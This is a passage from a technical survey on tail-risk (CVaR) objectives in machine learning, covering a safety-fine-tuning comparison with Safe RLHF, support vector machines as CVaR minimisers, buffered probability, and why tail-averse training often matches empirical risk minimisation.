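| New method, equal weights | 0.92 |
| New method, linear weights | 0.94 |
| New method, exponential weights | 0.96 |
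| New method, CVaR weights | 0.97 |

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that their models consistently give more safe answers than both baselines, but the versions with equal weights and with the VaR weight did not beat Safe RLHF. The comparison between equal weights and CVaR weights is the most informative, since only the spectrum differs. The CVaR weights, which emphasise the tail, did better, though the result for equal weights varied by about 0.05 across three training runs. The CVaR version had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and its answers had a lower win rate under the reward model.

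The cost model had also guided the training, so a high score from it is weaker evidence than one from an independent judge. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each version with Safe RLHF on a separate set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. It judged the exponential version less harmful on 28 per cent of prompts and more harmful on 20 per cent, with ties on the rest. The corresponding figures were 29 and 25 per cent for the CVaR version, and 38 and 40 per cent for the version with equal weights.

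## Support vector machines as tail-risk minimisers, from 2004

Support vector machines were developed without any theory of risk. In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik published a method that separates two classes with the plane farthest from its nearest training case. The method fails if no plane separates the classes perfectly, so in 1995 Corinna Cortes and Vapnik let cases violate the margin but added a penalty for doing so. The weight of that penalty has no natural scale. In 2000 Bernhard Schölkopf and three co-workers replaced it with a parameter ν between 0 and 1, which is easier to interpret because it acts as a fraction of the cases.

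Four years later, Gotoh and Takeda (2004) made the connection with finance in *A Linear Classification Model Based on Conditional Geometric Score*. They built a classifier by applying CVaR to the signed distances of the training cases from the plane, and proved that the ν-support vector machine finds the same plane whenever the lowest achievable CVaR is negative. Takeda and Sugiyama (2008), in *ν-Support Vector Machine as Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization*, showed that an extended version of the machine minimises CVaR for every usable ν.

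### From slack variables to CVaR

With the linear score $v^\top x - \gamma$, the ν-support vector machine solves

$$\min_{v,\gamma,r,u}\;\tfrac12\|v\|^2 - \nu r + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(v^\top x_i-\gamma)\ge r-u_i,\quad u_i\ge 0,\quad r\ge 0.$$

Here $r$ is the score that every case should reach on its own side of the plane, and the slack variable $u_i$ is how far case $i$ falls short of it. The objective rewards a large $r$ and penalises shortfalls and a long weight vector.

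The slack variables go first. At the optimum each one equals the shortfall, $u_i = (r - y_i(v^\top x_i-\gamma))_+$. Now let $e_i = -y_i(v^\top x_i-\gamma)$, which is positive when case $i$ is on the wrong side, and let $t=-r$. The last two terms of the objective become

$$-\nu r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i \;=\; \nu\left[\,t+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n (e_i-t)_+\right].$$

The expression in brackets is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, published in the same year as the machine. Minimising this expression over $t$ gives the CVaR of the $e_i$ at $\alpha=\nu$.

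The condition $r\ge 0$ could get in the way of this minimisation, but Kanamori, Takeda and Suzuki (2012), in *A Conjugate Property between Loss Functions and Uncertainty Sets in Classification Problems*, recall a short argument that it is redundant. Setting every variable to zero gives an objective of zero, so the optimal value is at most zero. It is also at least $-\nu r$, since the other two terms cannot be negative. Hence $r\ge 0$ at the optimum anyway. The machine therefore solves

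$$\min_{v,\gamma}\;\tfrac12\|v\|^2+\nu\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\nu(e).$$

Dividing the score $e_i$ by $\|v\|$ gives the margin error of a case, $d_i = e_i/\|v\|$, which is its signed distance from the plane. By positive homogeneity, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\nu(e)=\|v\|\,c$, where $c$ is the CVaR of the margin errors. For a given plane, the objective is therefore $\tfrac12\|v\|^2+\nu\|v\|c$. If $c$ is negative, the best length of $v$ is $-\nu c$ and the objective is $-\tfrac12\nu^2c^2$, so the optimal plane is the one with the lowest $c$. If no plane has a negative $c$, the best length is zero, and the solution $v=0$ does not define a plane.

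### The cases that determine the plane

The interpretation of ν as a fraction now follows from the definition of VaR. At the optimum, $-r$ is a VaR of the $e_i$, so at most a fraction ν of the cases score below $r$ on their own side and at least a fraction ν score $r$ or less. This second group includes the support vectors, the only cases that affect the plane.

The worst-case weights from the dual representation show how they do so. For CVaR, the opponent can give each case a weight $q_i$ of at most $1/(\nu n)$. The opponent must also give each class a total weight of one half, since otherwise the computer could lower the objective without limit by moving the threshold $\gamma$. The optimal weight vector is then

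$$v=\frac{\nu}{2}\,(z_+-z_-),$$

where $z_+$ and $z_-$ are weighted averages of the positive and the negative cases. No case has more than $2/(\nu n)$ of the weight within its own class, and subject to that cap the opponent brings $z_+$ and $z_-$ as close together as possible. (This geometric picture is older than the link with CVaR.)

The even split also puts an upper limit on ν, because $n_+$ positive cases can carry half the total weight only if $\nu\le 2n_+/n$. If 10 of 1,000 people are ill, for example, ν can be at most 0.02. Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues removed this limit in 2003 by averaging the shortfalls separately within each class, which gives the two classes equal influence.

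At the other end, when ν is at most $1/n$, CVaR equals the maximum loss. If a plane separates the classes, the result is the hard-margin machine of 1992, which Takeda and Sugiyama describe as minimising the margin error of the single worst case. A larger ν makes the plane less sensitive to one outlier, because the cap spreads the weight over more cases, but the outlier can still distort it. Later variants discard the most extreme cases.

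### When the tail is on the wrong side

Suppose there are ten cases with a single feature. The positive cases are at −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the negative cases are at 1, −1, −2, −3 and −4. By symmetry, no threshold is better than zero. The zero threshold misclassifies one case in each class, and the margin errors are 1, −1, −2, −3 and −4, each occurring twice.

| Tail fraction $\alpha=\nu$ | CVaR of margin errors | Length of $v$ |
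|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | −1.25 | 1.0 |
| 1 | −1.8 | 1.8 |

The threshold at zero is sensible for every α, but the ν-support vector machine does not produce it when α is 0.4 or less. At $\alpha=0.4$, half of each class's weight can fall on each of its two worst cases. Both weighted averages are then zero, so their difference is also zero and has no direction.

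Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also corrected this failure by fixing the length of $v$ at 1. The extended machine minimises the CVaR of the margin errors, whatever its sign. The drawback is that vectors of length 1 form the surface of a ball, which is not a convex set.

If the optimal CVaR is negative, the constraint $\|v\|=1$ can be relaxed to the convex ball $\|v\|\le 1$, because lengthening any $v$ with negative CVaR lowers its CVaR further, so the optimum lies on the surface. If the optimal CVaR is positive, shortening $v$ always lowers it, and a search of the ball returns $v=0$. The search must then be restricted to $\|v\|\ge 1$, which is not a convex region. Takeda and Sugiyama solve the convex problem for smaller and smaller ν until it returns $v=0$, then switch to a sequence of linear programmes with a cutting-plane search. They prove that this finds the global optimum in finitely many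 steps, though the number of steps can be very large.

The ordinary machine can fail over a wide range of tail fractions. Gotoh and Takeda tested both machines on three medical data sets, using ten rounds of training and testing. On the diabetes data, with 768 cases, the ν-support vector machine failed to return a plane in at least one round at every tail fraction they tried from 0.53 downwards. It fails when the tail contains too few correctly classified cases to outweigh the errors. On difficult data, the tail therefore has to be more than half of the sample, whereas a bank would look at the worst 5 per cent.

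| Data set | Test error, ν-machine | Test error, CVaR classifier | Best α for the CVaR classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 3.16% | 3.16% | 0.03 |
| Diabetes | 22.82% | 21.52% | 0.49 |
| Liver | 30.69% | 28.64% | 0.59 |

Gotoh and Takeda conclude that the non-convex range matters for accuracy, but their comparison supports this only weakly. They tried several tail fractions for each method and reported the best result, and the CVaR classifier could use every setting that works for the ν-machine as well as some others. On the diabetes and liver data, the error rates also varied between rounds with a standard deviation of roughly 6 to 7 percentage points, several times the differences in the table.

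### The bound of 2008

Takeda and Sugiyama wanted to explain why the extended machine predicts well. For a fixed ν in the convex range, they consider planes with a negative CVaR and prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data,

$$\text{error rate on new cases}\;\le\;\nu+G(\mathrm{VaR}_\nu)\;\le\;\nu+G(\mathrm{CVaR}_\nu),\qquad G(z)=\sqrt{\frac2n\left(\frac{K_n}{z^2}-1+\log\frac2\delta\right)}.$$

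Both risk measures apply to the margin errors on the training data. The factor $K_n$ depends on the radius of the data, grows slowly with $n$, and contains an unspecified constant. The function $G$ falls as its argument moves away from zero, so the plane with the most negative CVaR has the lowest right-hand bound.

The bound gives a reason to minimise CVaR once ν is fixed, but it is little guide to the classifier's accuracy because it is always above ν. On the diabetes data, ν has to be above about one half for the CVaR to be negative, so the theorem cannot guarantee an error rate below about one half, although the measured error was about 22 per cent. The bound also offers limited help in choosing ν, since a smaller ν lowers the first term but raises the second. The tighter bound contains VaR, and CVaR replaces it only because it is easier to handle. The theorem bounds the share of wrong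 labels on new cases, which is an average of the zero-one loss, not the size of the worst errors.

The justification is weaker still in the non-convex range. If the VaR is negative, the first inequality still holds, and lowering CVaR may lower the VaR. If the VaR is positive, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the error rate, $\nu-G(\mathrm{VaR}_\nu)$. Takeda and Sugiyama note that minimising CVaR may reduce this bound, but the error rate itself need not fall.

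### The soft-margin machine and buffered probability

The more common machine of Cortes and Vapnik minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty on the length of $v$. It contains no tail fraction, but Norton, Mafusalov and Uryasev (2017), in *Soft Margin Support Vector Classification as Buffered Probability Minimization*, connect it with CVaR by turning the question round. Instead of fixing a share of cases and asking for their average loss, one can fix a loss $z$ and ask for the largest share of cases whose average loss is at least $z$. This share is the buffered probability of exceeding $z$. For $z$ between the mean loss and the maximum,

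$$\mathrm{bPOE}_z(L)=\max\{\alpha:\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)\ge z\}=\min_{t<z}\frac{E[(L-t)_+]}{z-t}.$$

When the loss is the margin errors $d$ and $z=0$, the fraction inside the minimum becomes the average of $(1+d/(-t))_+$, which is the average hinge loss of a classifier whose weight vector $v$ has length $1/(-t)$. For a given plane, the buffered probability of misclassification is therefore the lowest average hinge loss over all lengths of $v$.

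In the ten-case example, the buffered probability is 0.4, because the group consists of the worst four cases, whose errors (two of 1 and two margin errors of −1) average exactly zero. The error rate is only 0.2. Buffered probability is never below the error rate, because the group contains every misclassified case along with enough correctly classified ones to balance them. It also depends on how large the errors are. If the two misclassified cases were at a distance of 3 from the plane, the error rate would stay at 0.2 but the buffered probability would rise to 0.6.

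The penalty moves the threshold $z$ below zero. Suppose the machine minimises the average hinge loss plus $k\|v\|$, where the length is not squared, as in Norton and colleagues' version. They show that the optimal objective value is a probability level $\alpha$, and that the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the cases has an average margin error of $-k/\alpha$. In the example with $k=0.2$, the best length is 0.5 and the objective is $0.4+0.1=0.5$. The worst five cases have margin errors of 1, 1, −1, −1 and −2, which average −0.4, equal to $-k/\alpha$. The parameters correspond less directly in the textbook version, which squares the length.

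The user of a ν-machine chooses the share of cases, and training pushes their average distance as far as possible to the correct side of the plane. In the soft-margin machine, the penalty determines a required average distance, and training minimises the share of cases that fall short of it. Buffered probability is not a coherent risk measure because it violates positive homogeneity. For example, doubling all the margin errors leaves the buffered probability of exceeding zero unchanged. The two approaches still produce the same family of planes as their parameters vary over the convex range.

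One support vector machine averages hinge losses over all the cases and another averages signed distances over the worst ones, yet they can produce the same classifier. The contrast between average-case and tail-averse training is therefore less sharp than it looks, and whether a method counts as risk-averse depends partly on which quantity one calls the loss.

*Error control and Neyman–Pearson classification with buffered probability and support vectors* later used buffered probability to design classifiers for problems in which the two kinds of error, such as false alarms and missed cases, need different control. It did so because the resulting optimisation problem is convex, unlike one that limits the ordinary error probability.

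### Other risk functions

If the ν-machine is CVaR plus a penalty, other risk measures can replace CVaR. Gotoh and Uryasev (2016), in *Support vector machines based on convex risk functions and general norms*, study minimising $F(e)$ plus a penalty on $v$, where $F$ is any convex function of the signed scores. Many familiar methods fit this form, including two in the table, LPBoost and AdaBoost, which combine many simple classifiers into one.

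| Method | $F$ | Monotone | Translation equivariant | Homogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-margin machine | maximum | yes | yes | yes |
| ν-machine, LPBoost | CVaR | yes | yes | yes |
| AdaBoost | entropic | yes | yes | no |
| Soft-margin machine | average hinge loss | yes | no | no |
| Logistic regression | average log loss | yes | no | no |
| Least-squares machine | average of $(1+e_i)^2$ | no | no | no |

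(The average hinge loss is a coherent summary of the hinge losses, of course. It loses two of the properties when one regards it as a function of the scores.)

Gotoh and Uryasev find monotonicity the easiest property to defend. The least-squares support vector machine violates it by penalising cases that are too far on the correct side of the decision boundary.

When $F$ is monotone and translation equivariant, the dual weights are again non-negative and sum to one. The free threshold $\gamma$ divides them equally between the classes, so the dual again moves two weighted averages, one from each class, towards each other. The same two properties explain the penalty on $v$. If the recorded features of every case may be off by a distance of up to $h$, the worst error raises each $e_i$ by $h\|v\|$. By monotonicity, $F$ is largest when every $e_i$ rises by this amount, and by translation equivariance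 its value is then $F(e)+h\|v\|$, so penalising the length of $v$ is the same as protecting against errors in the features.

Positive homogeneity simplifies the dual problem, and the plane is the same whether the limit on the length of $v$ is 1 or 10. But it also makes the robust objective $F(e)+h\|v\|$ equal to $\|v\|(c+h)$, where $c$ is now the risk of the margin errors under $F$. This objective has its minimum at $v=0$ if $c+h$ is positive for every plane, and has no minimum if $c+h$ is negative for some plane. A coherent measure therefore needs a squared penalty or a limit on the length, while the average hinge loss works with an unsquared penalty.

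None of this shows that coherent measures classify better, and Gotoh and Uryasev say explicitly that they do not use the word "coherence" to suggest it. The practical gain is flexibility. For example, if the share of positive cases after deployment is uncertain, one can take the worst case over a range of shares, which is also a coherent measure. One can also use a separate measure for each class, as Vitt and colleagues do.

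### Regression

Schölkopf and his co-workers proposed a version for predicting numbers in the same paper of 2000. It ignores residuals smaller than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and adds a charge of $\nu\varepsilon$ for the tolerance. Malandii and Uryasev (2024), in *Support Vector Regression*, minimise over $\varepsilon$ and obtain CVaR once more, this time of the absolute residuals:

$$\min_{\varepsilon}\left\{\nu\varepsilon+E\big[(|Z|-\varepsilon)_+\big]\right\}=\nu\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\nu(|Z|),$$

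where $Z$ is the target minus the prediction. Their main question is what such a regression estimates. Least squares estimates the mean of the target for given features, and minimising the average absolute residual estimates the median. Support vector regression estimates the midpoint between two symmetric quantiles, those at levels $\nu/2$ and $1-\nu/2$. (This holds in the limit of a large sample, if the penalty on $v$ fades away and the model can represent the midpoint.)

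For a symmetric distribution the midpoint is the median, whatever ν is, and it equals the mean if there is one. For a skewed distribution the midpoint depends on ν. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour and so a median of 0.69 hours. At $\nu=0.2$ the two quantiles are 0.11 and 2.30 hours, and the regression predicts 1.20 hours, above both the mean and the median. At $\nu\approx 0.32$ it predicts the mean. For skewed data, a tail-averse regression thus predicts a different quantity from the mean unless ν is tuned to match it.

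Malandii and Uryasev use this to explain a result of Dimitris Bertsimas and Ivan Paskov, who in 2020 trained regressions on the hardest subset of the data instead of a random one and found lower squared errors on new data. That procedure is support vector regression in its worst-case form. Predicting the mean minimises expected squared error, and a well-chosen ν can bring the midpoint close to the mean, so Malandii and Uryasev find the improvement unsurprising.

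### Detecting novelties

In novelty detection the training data contain only normal cases, and the task is to recognise a new case that does not belong with them. The one-class support vector machine, also due to Schölkopf and colleagues, computes a score $\langle w,\varphi(x)\rangle$ from a list of features $\varphi(x)$ and flags cases with low scores. Gasteratos, Jacquier and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty detection on path space*, credit Peter Tsyurmasto and co-workers with showing in 2014 that it solves

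$$\min_w\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(-\langle w,\varphi(X)\rangle\big)+\tfrac12\|w\|^2.$$

This is the ν-machine with every label positive and no free threshold in the score, up to the weight of the penalty. The tail consists of the least typical normal cases. A threshold at the VaR flags at most a fraction α of the training cases, so α limits the false-alarm rate on the training data.

Gasteratos and colleagues apply the method to paths, such as the position of a particle or an electrical signal over time. Their features are the terms of the path's signature, a sequence of repeated integrals that describe its shape. The product of two such terms is a sum of other terms, so if a polynomial replaces the kinked function $(x)_+$ in the CVaR formula, the smoothed CVaR depends on the distribution of paths only through the average signature. One can then minimise a polynomial instead of searching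 through simulated paths. But a polynomial approximation need not be increasing or convex, so the smoothed measure can lose the properties that made CVaR attractive.

They also tested whether a one-class machine could detect chemically modified RNA bases from the electrical signal of a sequencing device. For each position in a synthetic molecule, they trained on 3,000 readings from unmodified molecules and used another 100,000 to set the thresholds. The machine detected all three kinds of modification more often with signature features than with two standard features, the mean current and the duration of the signal. Both versions were one-class machines, so the experiment compares the features and does not test CVaR against the average.

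## Whether a tail-averse loss changes the classifier, from 2016

Replacing the average by a tail-averse measure is pointless if the same classifier minimises both. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that this happens in classification with the zero-one loss for a wide family of DRO objectives. They first circulated the result in 2016 and called it surprising, because DRO is meant to prepare a classifier for data unlike the training data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, added a short proof for CVaR, also with the zero-one loss.

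### The CVaR of an error rate

Suppose a classifier mislabels a share $e$ of the $n$ training cases. In the dual representation of CVaR, the opponent may give each case a weight of at most $1/(\alpha n)$. Only the $en$ mislabelled cases have a loss, so the opponent puts as much weight on them as the cap allows. That comes to $e/\alpha$, or to 1 if $e/\alpha$ is larger, because the weights sum to one. Therefore

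$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell_{0/1}) = \min\left(1,\, \frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

The right-hand side never falls as $e$ rises, so the classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR, whatever α is. At $\alpha = 0.2$, error rates of 8 and 10 per cent give CVaRs of 0.4 and 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.05$, both error rates give a CVaR of 1, and so does an error rate of 60 per cent. A small α therefore makes CVaR less useful for comparing the accuracy of classifiers. The ERM classifier is still optimal at $\alpha = 0.05$, but if its error rate is 5 per cent or more, every other classifier has the same CVaR.

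Little of this argument is specific to CVaR. Under the zero-one loss, any law-invariant risk measure is a function of the error rate alone, and monotonicity ensures that this function never decreases. The argument therefore covers every law-invariant coherent measure, as well as VaR and the entropic measure. Holland (2024) works through many such cases in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* and calls the phenomenon "criterion collapse". Without monotonicity, the outcome can be worse than a collapse into ERM. For example, the variance of the zero-one loss is $e(1-e)$, which is zero both for a perfect classifier and for one that is always wrong.

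Hu and colleagues' family uses an f-divergence, of which the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the best-known example, to limit how far the opponent may move. With a Kullback–Leibler limit of 0.5, an error rate of 10 per cent can rise to about 49.5 per cent in the worst case, and 20 per cent can rise to about 66 per cent. The worst-case rates are much higher than the original ones, but they rank the classifiers in the same order. Hu and colleagues point out that tuning a model's settings by worst-case error rate therefore selects the settings with the lowest ordinary error rate.

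### Losses that are rarely positive

Errors with different costs can lead to the same result if they are rare. Let $L$ be a loss that is never negative and is positive on at most a fraction α of the cases. The worst fraction α then contains all the positive losses, with zeros making up the rest, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{E[L]}{\alpha}.$$

For example, suppose that in 100 cases one classifier makes a single error with a loss of 10, and another makes ten errors with a loss of 1 each. Both have a mean loss of 0.1 and, at $\alpha = 0.1$, a CVaR of 1. CVaR does not penalise the large error more heavily here because the worst 10% of cases include all the errors of either classifier. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the CVaRs are 10 and 1. CVaR penalises large errors more than the mean does only if $\alpha$ is smaller than the share of cases with any loss.

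Hinge and log losses are positive on many correctly labelled cases too, so the identity rarely holds exactly in training. It can still be a good approximation. If $r$ is the average loss outside the tail, then

$$E[L] = \alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) + (1-\alpha)\,r .$$

If a network has a CVaR of 2 at $\alpha = 0.05$ and an average loss of 0.01 on the other 95 per cent of cases, its mean loss is about 0.11, and the tail accounts for over 90 per cent of it. Once a model fits most of the data well, the loss that ordinary ERM minimizes already comes mainly from the tail.

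### Restricting the opponent to categories

In all these proofs, the opponent can reweight every case separately. Hu and colleagues argue that this freedom makes the protection useless, and they remove it. In their alternative, the designer sorts the cases into categories, such as classes, strains of flu, or the places where someone collected the data. The opponent can change the share of each category but not the mix within it. If the Pearson divergence, another f-divergence, limits the change to a small δ, the worst-case error rate is

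$$e + \sqrt{\delta}\, s,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the error rate across categories, weighted by their size.

This measure can rank classifiers differently from ERM even under the zero-one loss. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5 per cent in a category containing 90 per cent of patients and 45 per cent in a category containing the other 10 per cent. Its overall error rate is 9 per cent, lower than that of a classifier with an error rate of 10 per cent in both categories. But $s$ is 0.12 for the uneven classifier and zero for the even one. At $\delta = 0.5$, their worst-case error rates are 17.5 and 10 per cent, so the even classifier is preferable.

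Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of DRO with ERM, using linear models on eight data sets. The table gives error rates in per cent for three of these, with the classes as categories. The worst case allows for a shift in class proportions.

| Data set | Measure | ERM | DRO, free opponent | DRO over classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | ordinary | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 |
| | worst case | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
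| Letter | ordinary | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 |
| | worst case | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satimage | ordinary | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| | worst case | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

DRO over classes had a lower worst-case error than ERM on seven of the eight data sets, all except Satimage, though usually with a higher ordinary error. The test used the same categories and the same δ as the training, so these gains are for a shift the designer had foreseen.

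DRO with a free opponent had higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve comparisons, eight with classes and four with subcategories. By the theorem, its worst-case error against a free opponent was therefore no better than ERM's, even though it was trained against such an opponent. The training minimised worst-case log loss, not worst-case error. When Hu and colleagues evaluated the three methods by log loss, each did best on the criterion it was trained to minimise.

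### Training on a surrogate

Tail-averse training on a surrogate therefore produces a different model, but whether that model assigns different labels depends largely on how flexible it is. The minimisation formula for CVaR shows that, at the best threshold $t$, training on CVaR minimises the average of $(\ell - t)_+$, which is ERM with a loss that stays at zero until $\ell$ reaches $t$. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for their DRO objectives, showing that any solution also solves ERM with a "steeper" loss, whose slope is the original slope times a factor that never falls as the loss grows.

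If the original surrogate is convex and depends only on $yf(x)$, the steeper loss is still Fisher consistent as long as its slope at the decision boundary is nonzero. The log loss at the boundary is $\log 2$, about 0.69, so CVaR meets this condition when $t$ is below 0.69. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, CVaR training then yields the same labels as ERM.

The game against the opponent also shows this. Suppose the trained classifier predicted the less likely label for some kind of case. That could be the best response only if the opponent had given this label extra weight. But the predicted label has the lower loss, so the opponent would do better to move that weight to the other label.

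Holland extends the result to other risk measures, including entropic risk, but excludes CVaR because it treats all losses below $t$ alike. If $t$ reaches $\log 2$, the optimal classifier may report a probability of one half even where one label is clearly more likely, which makes its choice of label there arbitrary.

When a model has little flexibility, the labels it assigns can change drastically. Holland gives an example with two available classifiers, whose scores are exact opposites. Suppose that 90 per cent of cases lie near the boundary and 10 per cent lie twice as far away, and that each classifier gets one of these groups right and the other wrong.

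| | Log loss, near cases | Log loss, far cases | Error rate | Mean loss | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on near cases | 0.13 | 4.02 | 10% | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Right on far cases | 2.13 | 0.02 | 90% | 1.92 | 2.13 |

For every α below about 0.19, minimizing CVaR selects the classifier that is wrong nine times out of ten. That classifier's largest loss is smaller only because the cases it gets wrong are closer to the decision boundary. That the CVaR solution differs from the ERM solution is therefore not evidence that it is better.

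Holland also trained neural networks on four standard image data sets with CVaR, a DRO objective, the entropic measure and two methods that hold the loss near a target level. For each method, Holland chose the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out data. Test accuracy was essentially the same for all methods. For the entropic measure, the chosen setting was plain ERM in every trial, and for CVaR the average chosen α was between 0.54 and 0.86, far from the extreme tail. The average test loss and the size of the network's parameters varied considerably between methods. Because accuracy determined the settings, the experiment shows that mild tail aversion need not reduce accuracy, but it did not measure the tail of the losses, where a benefit would appear.

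### Networks that fit every training case

A large neural network can often reach zero loss on every training case. Every coherent measure of a loss that is always zero is zero, so such a network minimises the mean, CVaR and the maximum at once. Networks with zero training loss can still behave differently on new data, but Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, in important cases, training with these different objectives leads to the same network.

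Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training cases. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the cases' feature vectors, so the total change is also a weighted sum of these vectors, even if the weights vary between steps. If the vectors are linearly independent, only one such sum makes the model fit every case exactly. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero from the same starting point must therefore end at the same parameters. ERM, fixed weights and a DRO method all converged to the same model in a small demonstration with six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one).

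The 2022 paper extends the result to very wide neural networks, where the difference from ERM's predictions vanishes as the width grows. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse, so a mild form such as a small penalty on the parameters is not enough. *Contextures* (2025) restates the conclusion that reweighting cannot improve on ERM in this setting because the resulting models are too similar to ERM's.

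For CVaR, the linear-model theorem applies whenever training reaches zero loss. The wide-network theorem also assumes that the weights settle at fixed positive values, but CVaR gives zero weight to every case outside the tail, so the theoretical case against it is less complete for networks than the paper's general conclusion suggests. The experiments that Zhai and colleagues cite are still consistent with that conclusion. Without regularisation, the test performance of DRO methods fell to that of ERM after enough training. In two comparative studies, none of the methods improved on ERM on most of the real applications.

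### Classifiers that choose at random

Zhai and colleagues (2021) avoid the equivalence with ERM by using a randomised classifier. Suppose five classifiers are each wrong on 10 per cent of cases, with no two wrong on the same case. At $\alpha = 0.1$, each has a CVaR of 1. If a computer picks one of the five at random for each prediction, half of the cases have a 20 per cent chance of an error and the rest have none. The average error rate is still 10 per cent, but the CVaR of the cases' expected losses is 0.2.

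Randomising never raises this CVaR if the average error rate $e$ stays the same. The CVaR is at most 1 because each case's expected loss is at most 1, and it is at most $e/\alpha$ because the weights are capped. A deterministic classifier's CVaR equals the smaller of these two limits, so it is the highest possible for that error rate.

The example makes randomising look more useful than it is. At least four of the five classifiers are right on every case, so a deterministic majority vote would make no errors. Randomising has an advantage over voting when voting cannot correct the models' errors. Suppose there are only two models, one right on 60 per cent of the cases and the other right only on the remaining 40 per cent. Choosing between them by coin toss gives every case an expected loss of 0.5. Compared with using the better model alone, this lowers the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ from 1 to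 0.5 but raises the average error rate from 0.4 to 0.5. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the same trade-off in their method, which improves the tail by lowering accuracy for the majority.

Löhr and colleagues distinguish the CVaR of the losses a randomised classifier actually incurs from the CVaR of its expected losses. The mixture of five still gets one prediction in ten wrong, so the CVaR of its actual losses at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 1, as before. The lower figure is the CVaR of expected losses, which describes the risk each person faces before the draw. This distinction matters most when the same people use a system many times, because a deterministic classifier fails the same tenth of them every time, while the mixture spreads the errors out. But repeated use also lets people abuse the system. Zhai and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps applying for a credit card until the random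 choice is an approval.

To build a good mixture, they adapt boosting, a method that trains a sequence of models and gives more weight to the cases that earlier models got wrong. A linear programme then sets the probability of choosing each model so as to minimise the CVaR of the expected zero-one losses on validation data. In the more practical of their two algorithms, α-AdaLPBoost, a case's weight grows exponentially with the number of earlier models that mislabelled it. The set of models is the same for every α, and only the mixing probabilities change.

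Suppose the learner can produce a model with a weighted error rate of at most $g$ for any choice of weights. Zhai and colleagues prove that the mixture's CVaR on the training data is then at most $g + \delta$ if the mixture has on the order of $(\log n)/\delta^2$ models. For 50,000 cases and $\delta = 0.1$, this means at least 500 models. They trained 50 or 100 and found that improvement was slow after about 30.

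Zhai and colleagues tested α-AdaLPBoost on reoffending data (COMPAS), photographs of celebrities with or without blond hair, and two standard sets of small images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). On all four, the mixture had a much lower test CVaR than a single ERM network when α was small and nearly the same CVaR when α was large. With 30 models, training took three to six times as long as ERM. They did not compare the result with a random mixture of ordinary ERM networks. Mixing alone can lower the CVaR of expected losses, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from boosting.

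### Reports that are no longer honest

Even when the labels stay the same, tail-averse training can change the probabilities that a classifier reports. The log loss is proper, meaning its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. Löhr and colleagues prove that a proper loss generally loses this property under CVaR. Apart from some technical conditions, the proof is as follows. Suppose that when the model reports the true probabilities, some labels would produce a loss above the threshold $t$ and others a loss below it. Slightly raising the reported probabilities of the labels above the threshold reduces their losses. The losses of the other labels rise, but they don't affect the CVaR as long as they stay below $t$.

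In their example, the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5.

| Report | Loss if the likely label occurs | Loss if the rare label occurs | Expected excess over 0.5 | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.59 |

The best report lowers the likely label's probability until the loss on that label reaches the threshold. The same happens with the Brier score, the squared error of the reported probabilities. At a threshold of 0.25, the best report gives the likely label a probability of about 0.65 and the other label about 0.35.

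The dual representation gives these altered probabilities a meaning. Suppose every case in the population has the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The opponent can make any outcome up to twice as common, so the rare label's probability can rise to 0.4. The CVaR-optimal report is 0.6 and 0.4, which are the true probabilities in this worst-case population. In that sense, the model hedges as the designer asked. Someone who actually suffers the log loss and fears that rare outcomes may become more common should want this report.

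The hedge has serious drawbacks, however. In the example with the threshold of 0.5, every true probability above 0.61 produces a report of 0.61. A patient who is 65 per cent likely to be healthy and one who is 99 per cent likely therefore get the same report, and no later correction can separate them. A doctor who uses these reports to treat anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of illness would treat both, although the second patient has only a 1 per cent chance.

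The other drawback appears when $\alpha$ is small. Let $e$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. Among cases with the same features, the opponent can select all those with the rarer label and an equal number with the more common one. These balanced cases make up a share $2e$ of the population. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $2e$, the opponent can put all the weight on them, and the features then contain no information about the label. The best response is to predict a probability of one half for every case whose label is uncertain. At $\alpha = 0.05$, an unavoidable error rate of 2.5 per cent is enough to cause this. In experiments, Löhr and colleagues similarly found that uniform predictions scored well on CVaR but had a much higher mean loss.

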